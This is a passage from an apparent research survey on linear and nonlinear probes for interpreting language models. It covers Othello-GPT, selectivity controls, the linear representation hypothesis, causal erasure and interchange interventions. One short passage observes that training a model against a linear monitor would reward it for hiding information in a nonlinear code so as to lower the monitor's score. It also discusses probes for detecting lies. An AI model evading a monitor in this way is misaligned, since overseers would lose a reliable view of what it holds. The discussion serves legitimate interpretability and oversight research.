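where A(c) is the best accuracy of any probe with complexity at most c. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can fit shuffled labels. Hewitt and Liang's table can serve as a rough illustration, with accuracy on random tags standing in for complexity. The 10-unit MLP drops out, because the linear probe matches its 97.2% on the real tags with a control score about nine points lower. The large MLP survives, but moving up to it from the linear probe buys 0.1 points of accuracy for 21.6 points of complexity. On such plots, fixed word vectors sometimes did better than the activations of language models that take context into account. Pimentel and his colleagues concluded that part-of-speech tagging is too easy a test and recommended parsing whole sentences instead.

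Lee and Kondor look for a principled family of nonlinear probes. If two models with linear output layers always give the same output scores, then under mild conditions their final activations differ only by an affine change of coordinates (an invertible linear map plus a shift). A claim about what a representation contains should not depend on which model's coordinates we use, so if the family contains a probe, it should also contain that probe adjusted to the other coordinates. They also require the probes to form a finite-dimensional linear space, which keeps them simple. They prove that the only families meeting both requirements, apart from the trivial one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1.

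A one-dimensional example shows why ReLU fails. Shifting x² by t gives x² − 2tx + t², which is still a polynomial of degree 2. Shifting ReLU(x) by different amounts gives functions with kinks in different places, and no finite set of them can be combined to produce all the others. MLPs of a given size still pass the symmetry test, because their first layer can absorb any affine change. They fail the other requirement, because the sum of two MLPs with two hidden units each may need four. The symmetry is exact only at the final layer, as Lee and Kondor acknowledge, while probes often read middle layers.

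The degree of a polynomial probe measures its complexity in a way that doesn't depend on the coordinates. In the subject-verb experiment, going from degree 1 to a single product of two weighted sums raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points. A probe with every possible product did worse, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on training data but only 0.82 to 0.87 on test data. Degree 2 didn't help with detecting whether one word is singular or plural, where its balanced accuracy was 0.917, against 0.919 for a linear probe. The gain in the subject-verb experiment therefore seems to come from comparing two words.

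But comparing two values is simple by all of these measures. Agreement between a and b has a short description, provides a full bit of usable information to very small MLPs, and has a degree of only 2. Penalising a probe's complexity therefore reveals when it has memorised 10,000 words, but not when it has performed a single multiplication that the model never did.

### A selectivity check on recent models

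Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a control to check a nonlinear probe on six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He gave them 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an object's colour, and tested whether the answer could be decoded from any layer. He first tried the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to an earlier activation and needs no training. He counted a task as decodable if the right token was among the decoder's top ten for at least 10% of examples. The logit lens met this threshold in 61 of the 72 task-model combinations, and Nadaf lists five that only an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units could decode.

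For each MLP, Nadaf trained an identical control probe after randomly reassigning the answers among the inputs, and he required the real probe to beat it by at least 0.05. On the colour task, the real probes had the right colour in their top ten for 82% to 88% of examples across the six models, but the control probes scored 88% to 99%. The data contain only about eight colours, so a probe that lists colours whatever the input will usually include the right one. Without the control, Nadaf would have declared the task decodable by the MLP in all six models.

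The activations may still contain the colour. In three of the models, the logit lens ranked the right colour in the top ten of the whole vocabulary for 39% to 73% of examples. The MLP's top-ten score doesn't measure what it found, because with so few colours a high score was too easy to get.

Most of Hewitt and Liang's test words had appeared in training, so a probe could score well on their control by memorising the random answers. Nadaf tested on inputs the probe had never seen, whose random answers it could not have learned, so his control instead measures how well a probe scores by guessing common answers.

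The five combinations that only the MLP could decode also need some caution. Nadaf compared the MLP with the logit lens and with a version that rescales and shifts each coordinate, but not with a trained linear probe. A linear probe might have read some of the five, as one later did for the board state of Othello-GPT, a network trained on game moves. The five also vary in strength. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the MLP scored 0.912 and its control 0.346. For capitals in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the MLP scored 0.118 and its control 0.007. The MLP's score there is 17 of 144 test prompts, or about two countries' worth.

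### Designing a control for a truth probe

A control is useful only if it targets the shortcut the probe might take. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give an example with linear probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer at once. The probe predicted which insertions would produce the right answer. Activations from some positions in the reasoning work better than others, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gave every position its own random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All activations from one question stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC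 was 0.836 for the real probes and 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls.

A nonlinear truth probe might learn facts from its labels, such as that Paris goes with France. One way to test for this is to pair countries and write four statements for each pair.

| Statement | Real label | Control label if the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | false |
| Lima is the capital of Peru | true | false |
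| Lima is the capital of France | false | true |
| Paris is the capital of Peru | false | true |

Each city and each country appears once with each label, so, as in the agreement problem, neither predicts the label by itself. For the control, a coin is flipped for each pair of countries. Heads keeps the pair's four labels and tails reverses them all, and the same flip applies to every wording of the statements. The control then has the same activations and the same balance of labels as the real task, but a probe has to memorise the result of each flip. Averaging over several rounds of flips would guard against a lucky draw.

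The probe should face three test sets: new wordings of the statements it trained on, new pairs of countries, and new subjects altogether, such as who wrote which book. The control is informative only on the new wordings, since nobody can predict the coin for an unseen pair. Success on the other two sets has to be compared with other baselines. These are a linear probe, the same nonlinear probe on an untrained copy of the model, and the same nonlinear probe given only fixed word vectors for the two names. The word vectors matter because those for "Paris" and "France" may be similar enough for a probe to match them unaided. A finer version, which Hewitt and other colleagues introduced in 2021 as conditional probing, asks how much the activations R add once the probe already has the word vectors B:

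gain = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

| Result for the nonlinear probe | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Real and random labels both decoded on new wordings, but chance on new countries | The probe can memorise facts, and probably did |
| Success on new countries, but chance on new subjects | The probe found something about places and capitals, not about truth in general |
| Success on new subjects, matched by the linear probe | The signal is linearly accessible, and the nonlinear probe was unnecessary |
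| Success on new subjects, matched by word vectors but not by the linear probe | The probe can do the matching itself from the meanings of the words |
| Success on new subjects, with all three baselines near chance | Training gave the activations something that a nonlinear probe can use across subjects |
| Chance on all three test sets | This probe failed with this training data, though the information may still be present |

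If the probe succeeds on new subjects, a high score on random labels is no longer much of an objection. That score shows that the probe had enough capacity to memorise labels, but memorising facts about capitals would not have helped it with books.

The fifth result best supports the claim that a nonlinear probe has found truth in the model, but it has two possible explanations. The model may have computed whether the statement is true and stored the result in a nonlinear form. Or the activation may hold both the model's own answer (Paris) and the statement's answer (Lima), and the probe may have learned to check whether they match. That rule could carry over from capitals to books even if the model never compares the two answers.

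## Do models store things that only a nonlinear reader can recover?

For one small network, Othello-GPT, researchers have worked out whether a successful nonlinear probe found a nonlinear code or combined two things the network stored separately.

### The board that linear probes missed

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on transcripts of the board game Othello. A transcript is only a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network had to predict a legal next move, and nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began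 with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still erred only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to decode whether each square was empty, black or white. After the seventh layer, where the MLP did best, the errors were:

| Probe | Untrained network (%) | Trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7 | 22.2 |
| MLP | 26.2 | 1.7 |

The linear probe's error was at least 20% at every layer. Judged by that probe alone, training had added very little information about the board. The MLP's error, however, was 26.2% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. An untrained network also keeps the moves distinct, so an unlimited probe could have worked out the board from its activations. This MLP could not, so the network must have learned most of that computation during training.

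Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a sceptic could instead have concluded from the failed linear probes that the network's internal states were so entangled that it might not have learned to represent the board at all.

### Mine and yours

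Both conclusions depended on black and white being the right labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained probes on the same network to decode whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly better than the MLP's accuracy with black and white.

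Absolute colour combines relative colour with whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If +1 stands for black, then

colour = m × t

This is the agreement problem from the toy example, so a linear probe cannot find a disc's colour from m and t, even if the activation encodes each of them clearly.

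The size of the linear probe's error fits this explanation. About 47% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would get about half the discs wrong, or 23.5% of all squares. Their linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer. Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after just the first layer's attention step.

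Relative colour is also more useful to the network. A legal move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The network can use this same rule on every turn if it represents discs as "mine" and "yours", but it would need a separate rule for each player if it represented them as black and white. Some of its attention heads attend only to every other move, as one would expect if the network tracks the two players separately.

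Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello-GPT and got nearly the same numbers. Linear probes reached about 75% accuracy when pieces were labeled black or white, and 99.5% when they were labeled mine or yours.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello transcripts and looked for a linear map to align one model's final-layer activations with another's. The models matched closely, and in some cases a map learned without paired examples reached 99% accuracy. This method needs no labels, so the researchers' ideas about colour cannot bias the result. But a match between two models is mainly evidence that they have learned a similar layout of the board, and weaker evidence that they track whose disc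 is on which square.

### Editing the board

Both groups also edited the activations to test whether the network relies on the board to choose its moves. Li and colleagues adjusted an activation by gradient descent until their MLP probe decoded a different state for one square, and repeated this at each later layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If N moves were legal, they took the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On a second set of boards, which no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

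Nanda and colleagues needed only addition to edit the model's representation of the board. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction.

| Edit | Errors after flipping a disc | Errors after erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
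| Adding the linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Editing through a black-and-white probe probably worked because the MLP probe had learned to combine relative colour with the turn. On any given turn, changing only one disc from white to black is the same as changing whose disc it is, so gradient descent through the probe could still find the variable that the network used.

The edits also showed that the network does not always depend on the board. In a one-layer Othello-GPT, Hazineh and colleagues could decode the board linearly about as well as after the first layer of a larger network, but editing this board representation had no effect on the predicted moves. Editing the last two layers of their eight-layer network also had no effect, although linear probes were close to their best there. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the right moves often appear at an earlier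 layer than the complete board, perhaps because a nearly full board allows shortcuts. Editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

Othello-GPT supports part of each side's case in the dispute over nonlinear probes. The nonlinear probe correctly showed that the network represented the board, which researchers using only linear probes would have missed until someone thought of the right labels. But the linear probes did worse because they were trained to predict each disc's color, while the network stored whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. The gap therefore doesn't show that the network stored the board in a nonlinear code, or that it ever computed which discs were black, because the MLP probe could have computed color itself by multiplying ownership by whose turn it was.

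Splitting the data by whose turn it was would have revealed this. On Black's turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe trained only on those turns would have succeeded. A second probe trained only on White's turns would have succeeded too, with the colours reversed. When only a nonlinear probe works, researchers can split the data by a suspected second variable and fit a linear probe to each part. This is an easy test of whether the model stores the underlying variables linearly.

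### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The Othello result became early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, which now underlies much interpretability research. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the phrase up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Their survey distinguishes the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from the weak form, that they represent some of them that way.

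One solid counterexample would refute the strong form. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a failure for one feature is not evidence about the next. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak form should be called a hypothesis, and argue that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data.

Whether Othello-GPT supports the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis depends on what counts as a feature, because "mine" has a direction in the network and "black" does not. The strong form is false even there if both count as features that the network uses, but the network supports it if only "mine" counts. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents distance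 squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that the hypothesis tends to combine. The first is that a layer represents features linearly, meaning that its activation is a sum of directions, one for each active feature. The second is that a linear reader can recover those features from the activation. The first can be true without the second, because when many directions overlap, a weighted sum of the activation's values can fail to separate one feature from the rest.

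Results also vary between relations in the same model. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive. The models may have stored the rarer facts in another form, or they may not have learned them well.

### Why one would expect linear codes

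The architecture of a transformer gives some reason to expect linear codes. Its activations form what researchers call the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output:

next activation = activation + attention output + MLP output

Most components take their input from this total through weighted sums. Each hidden unit in an MLP computes ReLU(w · x + u), which is a linear probe followed by a cut-off at zero. Attention heads copy information between tokens by multiplying activations by a matrix. The unembedding, the final step, scores every possible next token with a weighted sum. Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear features are convenient because each neuron can then select a different subset of them.

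Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turn this into a theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. If a component reads a feature by taking w · x, then two activations that give the same reading can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. So the part of the activation that carries the feature lies in a fixed subspace, whatever the rest of the text is about. But the theorem counts something as a feature only if a linear map can decode it, so it does not settle whether a model also has features that no linear map can decode.

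Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output step with an MLP. The network answered about 95% of held-out problems correctly. A linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%, although guessing would have scored about 1%. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern and the linear probe succeeded, so training with a nonlinear output step can still produce a linear code.

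In an ordinary transformer, a middle layer can pass on two values without storing whether they agree, because the next block includes an MLP that can compare them. The architecture gives a reason to expect linear codes for the values a computation uses and for any result that has to reach the unembedding. It gives much less reason to expect a linear code at every layer for everything that could be computed from those values. Garg and colleagues' bounds give a reason not to expect one, since they show that linear decoding needs extra neurons.

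Still, a network that needs a comparison for its own task may well store the result linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on a reasoning test from psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether they show the same relation, which they do if both pairs match or both are mismatched. An obvious method is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. Researchers found these intermediate results after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, which is a linear operation, but could not find them in any set of individual neurons.

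### Circles and helices

The best-known counterexamples to the strong form are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such counterexamples with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. They grouped similar directions and examined the shape that the activations formed within each group. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle.

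Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also put the activation at points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 and 10 questions right, which is no better than chance, so its circles are evidence that it represents the days in order but not that it can calculate with them.

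Counting forward by two days means rotating by two sevenths of a turn, which requires both coordinates of the circle. This is why Engels and colleagues call the feature irreducible: no choice of axes splits it into two independent features, or into two that are never active together. It doesn't follow that a linear probe cannot decode the day. Let day k, numbered from 0 to 6, lie at x = cos(2πk/7), y = sin(2πk/7). To detect day j, a linear probe can compute

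score = cos(2πj/7) · x + sin(2πj/7) · y = cos(2π(k − j)/7)

The score is 1 for the right day and at most 0.62 for any other, so a threshold of 0.8 always picks out the right day. Engels and colleagues say in a footnote that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Their circular probe was a linear map from the activation to two coordinates.

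A linear probe's success on a circle also depends on the label. A straight line can cut off any run of neighbouring points, so a linear probe can detect the weekend on the circle of days. It cannot pick out the months with 31 days on the circle of months, because most of them alternate with shorter ones. An MLP could learn to do this from the circle alone, so its success would not mean that the model had stored the lengths of the months.

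Numbers seem to have a related shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark, cited in Lee and colleagues' survey, found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition along a helix. A helix has one coordinate that keeps growing and others that go round in a circle, so it can encode both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. The helix takes up several dimensions, but a linear reader can recover each of them.

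Circles and helices are therefore good evidence that some features don't have a single direction, but they do little to show that a model holds something only a nonlinear probe can decode.

### Codes that a linear reader cannot decode

Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a single running activation, provide a stronger counterexample. Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they call onion representations. Geiger and colleagues explain that each symbol has its own direction, and its position in the sequence sets the order of magnitude of the vector along that direction. The activation is the sum of these vectors.

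An invented example with two symbols and two positions shows why a linear probe fails here. The first symbol contributes 1 along its direction, and the second contributes 0.1.

| Sequence | Amount along A | Amount along B | First symbol | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.1 | 0 | A | A |
| AB | 1 | 0.1 | A | B |
| BA | 0.1 | 1 | B | A |
| BB | 0 | 1.1 | B | B |

The two amounts always add up to 1.1, so the four activations lie on a straight line. Going down the table, the first symbol changes once, and a linear probe can place its threshold there. The second symbol changes at every step, so no single threshold works. A nonlinear reader can identify the larger contribution, subtract it, and then decode the smaller one. The activation does contain the second symbol, and a network that repeats the sequence has to recover it.

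Relabelling the variable made a linear probe work in Othello-GPT, but it does not help here, because the task requires the symbol in the second position itself. Onion representations therefore show that a trained network can store a variable it needs in a form that no linear probe can decode. But the networks were small, and the task strongly favoured compressing a whole sequence into one activation. That compression is less necessary in a transformer, which keeps a separate activation for every token and can attend to earlier ones.

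Evidence of this kind from ordinary language models is weaker. White and colleagues replaced a linear probe for sentence structure with a nonlinear one based on a radial basis function kernel, which compares activations by the distance between them. The nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure somewhat better, which they took to mean that BERT encodes part of its syntax nonlinearly. As in the first Othello result, a nonlinear probe did better than a linear one, but here no second experiment explains the gap. The kernel may have found a nonlinear code, or it may have combined linear features that nobody had thought to probe for, as Lee and Kondor's product probe did with the number of a subject and a verb.

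### Linear decoding can also be cheap

So far, a linear probe's success has counted as fairly good evidence that a model represents a property. Sam Marks questioned this in a January 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* Another researcher had suggested that when a language model linearly represents two features, it may often linearly represent their XOR too, even where the model has no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to disprove it.

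He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others. He then trained linear probes on Llama 2 13B's activations at the final full stop. One label was whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. It is hard to see how this would be useful to a model. The probes still decoded such labels with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements in every case he tried.

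A linear probe might be able to decode the XOR just because the activation is high-dimensional, so Marks repeated the test after shuffling the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they scored no better than 75% on the XOR, which a linear threshold can reach by getting three of the four combinations right. Training had therefore made the XOR linearly decodable. Readers of the post offered several explanations, including interference. If the model encodes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, and the difference is consistent, a linear probe can use that difference to decode the XOR even though no part of the model specifically computes it.

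The effect is not universal. One commenter tried a similar test with "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes for the two features were over 90% accurate, but probes for the XOR reached only 75%. Another reported that XOR probes on Pythia 70M exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer at one stage of training.

If XORs are common, linear probes ought to generalise worse than they do. Suppose a probe learns to detect a from examples in which b is always off. Let a be +1 or −1, and let q be the XOR feature, coded so that it equals a when b is off and −a when b is on. If the activation holds a with strength s and q with strength r, the two are indistinguishable in training, and a standard linear probe gives them weights in proportion to s and r. Its score is then

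b off: s²a + r²a = (s² + r²)a

b on: s²a − r²a = (s² − r²)a

With equal strengths, the score is zero whenever b is on, so the probe is useless there. If s is twice r, the score falls from 5r²a to 3r²a, and the probe still gets every case right. Such a difference in strength may be why probes often transfer reasonably well. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their XOR showed up only from the sixth onwards. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation*, a probe needed larger weights for an XOR than for a single input, with squared weights adding up to about 267 and 46 respectively. This would have a similar effect, because most training methods for probes penalise large weights.

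*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes a more general argument. A weighted sum of enough nonlinear features, even random ones, can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. A linear probe can therefore score highly even if the model has not given the property its own place in the representation. The property may instead be one of many that a rich set of features happens to make linearly readable, and account for only a small share of the variation in the representation.

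Linear probes thus raise the same question as nonlinear ones. A linear probe might detect a mismatch between a model's belief and its assertion even if the model never compares the two, so detecting lies with a linear probe would not prove that the model has its own signal for lying.

### Has anyone found a nonlinear variable that a language model uses?

Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. They use "causal variable" to mean a step in the model's computation that an intervention can change, with the predicted effects. They knew of the onion representations and the circles, but the onion representations came from small networks trained on a single task, and they classed the circles as multidimensional linear features.

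By late 2026, no one seems to have found a clear case of a model storing something that only a nonlinear reader can recover. A survey from that year by Lee and colleagues lists circular representations of days and months, and spiral representations of numbers and the periodic table, all of which can lie in a linear subspace of a few dimensions. The closest case in their table is a nonlinear code for the word "an" in the final layer of GPT-2 Large. But the table records the shapes of representations, which don't show that the model's output depends on the nonlinear part.

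This record is hard to interpret because few researchers have used methods that could find a nonlinearly stored variable. The studies of language models that Geiger and colleagues review, on topics including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and truthfulness, all assume that a linear transformation will reveal the relevant variable if it exists. Lee and colleagues found that many papers adopt the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption to justify their tools. Most of these results also come from models whose training did not reward hiding information from a probe. Training a model against a linear monitor would reward this, because the model could lower the monitor's score while keeping the information in a nonlinear code.

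When a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one on an ordinary pretrained model, though, the evidence so far suggests that the probe is more likely combining linearly encoded features than reading a finished answer that the model stores nonlinearly.

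## How can one tell whether the model uses what the probe reads?

A nonlinear probe can be accurate even if the rest of the model doesn't use the answer the probe gives. This is true whether the probe reads a finished answer or computes one from other information in the activation. To find out whether the model uses the answer, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes, as they did with the representation of the board in Othello-GPT.

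### Decodable but idle information

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a property was useless for the task, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a network receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. Another version had the same number of examples but mixed the tenses. They then used an MLP probe with 200 hidden units to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences.

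For a network that averages its states over the words of a sentence, the tense probe scored 82.9% when the network was trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it was trained on the past tense alone (chance is 50%). Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object. The probe could not have memorised verbs, because its test verbs did not appear in its training data. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still above chance and nearly equal.

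Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could identify the strings containing it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information. A bigger probe was not reliably more accurate, so an overpowered probe does not explain the result. A network with spare capacity seems to keep some irrelevant information because training never penalises it.

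### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring the damage. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations onto the space perpendicular to the directions that the probe relied on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does more than a point better than always guessing the commonest label.
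4. Pass the cleaned activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it still predicts words.

Any large change to an activation might do harm, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives results for the final layer, where BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any erasure.

| Property | Linear probe (%) | Words predicted after erasing the property (%) | After erasing random directions (%) |
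|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries easily, but erasing them did no harm. Erasing parts of speech did much more harm than erasing random directions, and accuracy recovered to 92.7% when Elazar and colleagues supplied the 45 tags again and retrained the output step. Erasing grammatical relations caused a huge drop, but this result is less clear because the procedure removed 738 directions from activations with 768 coordinates, and removing a similar number of random directions did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasure.

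Whether the model uses a property also depends on the task and the layer. In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase boundaries from the final layer lowered accuracy by about a point, and erasing them from the middle layers had the largest effect. When part-of-speech information was erased, BERT made the kind of mistake one would predict, replacing "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final".

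This procedure fails for a property that only a nonlinear probe can decode. In the earlier example, where the label is whether a and b agree, no linear probe beats guessing, so the procedure would stop before removing anything. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe performs at chance, the model cannot be using the information, but a nonlinear next layer could use information that a linear probe cannot decode.

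They expected that nonlinear erasers could later replace the linear one, but no eraser can remove the agreement between a and b without damaging a, b or both, because a and b determine whether they agree. If the model then performs worse, it may have needed a or b for another purpose.

Erasure can also miss a property that the model uses. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had evidently recovered most of the information.

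An edit that harms only certain tasks is better evidence that the model uses the edited information for those tasks than an edit that harms performance broadly. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, and removed the single direction separating the two from its activations. The model's accuracy on navigation problems described in words fell by 27.6 points, while its accuracy on Boolean expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. In two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, probes could decode spatial information from the pathway for understanding images, but removing directions there damaged performance broadly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this pathway does not provide causal control over spatial reasoning. The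 models may still use the information, since such broad damage cannot show whether they do.

### Editing along a probe's gradient

Researchers can also use a probe to change a property's value. The gradient of the probe's error with respect to the activation shows which small change would most quickly bring its prediction closer to a chosen target. They take many small steps,

x ← x − s · ∇ₓ error(probe(x), target)

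where s sets the size of each step, and then let the model continue from the edited activation. This works with any differentiable probe, linear or not.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, studied this question using the locations of cities. They trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, and MLPs did consistently better than linear probes. They then had one of the models, GPT-Neo, complete a sentence about which country a given city is in. Moving the activation towards the city's true location for 80 steps raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Moving it away from the true location cut accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

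Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates could hardly help because the model was already close to its best. But the collapse alone is weak evidence that the model uses location, since pushing an activation far enough in many directions will ruin a prediction. Chen and colleagues also ran a more specific test, which gives stronger evidence. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then edited Tokyo's activation in an earlier layer towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. Random noise did not affect the classifier's accuracy.

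Nonlinear probes make edits harder to interpret, because a flexible probe may respond to tiny changes that the rest of the model ignores, much as an image classifier can mislabel a photograph after changes that no person would notice. If an edit produces the intended probe reading but the model's output stays the same, the model may not use the property, or the edit may have changed the probe's reading without changing how the model represents the property.

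### Swapping parts between inputs

We can take the new value from another input instead of inventing one. Suppose we think a network holds a at some layer and later compares it with b. We run it on a base input with a = +1 and b = +1, and on a source input with a = −1. Then, in the base run, we replace the part of the activation that we think holds a with the same part of the source activation, and let the network finish. If we are right, its answer should change from "agree" to "differ".

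This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the proposed algorithm would. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that if IIA is 1 for every variable, all possible interventions have the same effect on the network and on the algorithm.

The hard part is finding where the network holds a, which may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns this from data. It uses an invertible map φ to rewrite the activation in new coordinates, some of which it reserves for a:

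z = φ(x)

z′ = z, with the coordinates for a copied from the source

x′ = φ⁻¹(z′)

In the original method, φ is a rotation. Training adjusts φ, with the model's weights frozen, until the model's output after each swap matches the algorithm's. Researchers then measure IIA on new swaps, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. The original paper reports a map with an IIA of 100%.

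Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a variable spread across neurons, and it tests behaviour directly. But *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes the DAS rotation as trained to maximise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the same quantity later used as evidence. Unlike a probe trained on labels, which has no access to the model's output, a DAS map is fitted to produce the behaviour that is supposed to confirm it. The strength of that evidence therefore depends heavily on how much freedom the map has.

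### Should a probe copy the component that reads the activation?

Pimentel and colleagues proposed the architectural bottleneck principle, which limits the probe by giving it the same form as the model component that would read the activation. In terms of usable information, the family V of allowed probes is the set of functions that the component could compute with any weights. Under this principle, the probe for a model's final output step should be linear because that step is linear. When Pimentel and colleagues made their attention probe use the same matrix twice, a restriction that a real attention head doesn't have, the information it extracted about sentence structure fell from 28 to 23 bits. A probe simpler than the component can therefore underestimate what the component could extract.

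The same reasoning seems to justify an MLP probe with one hidden layer, as long as that layer is no wider than the hidden layer of the model's next MLP.

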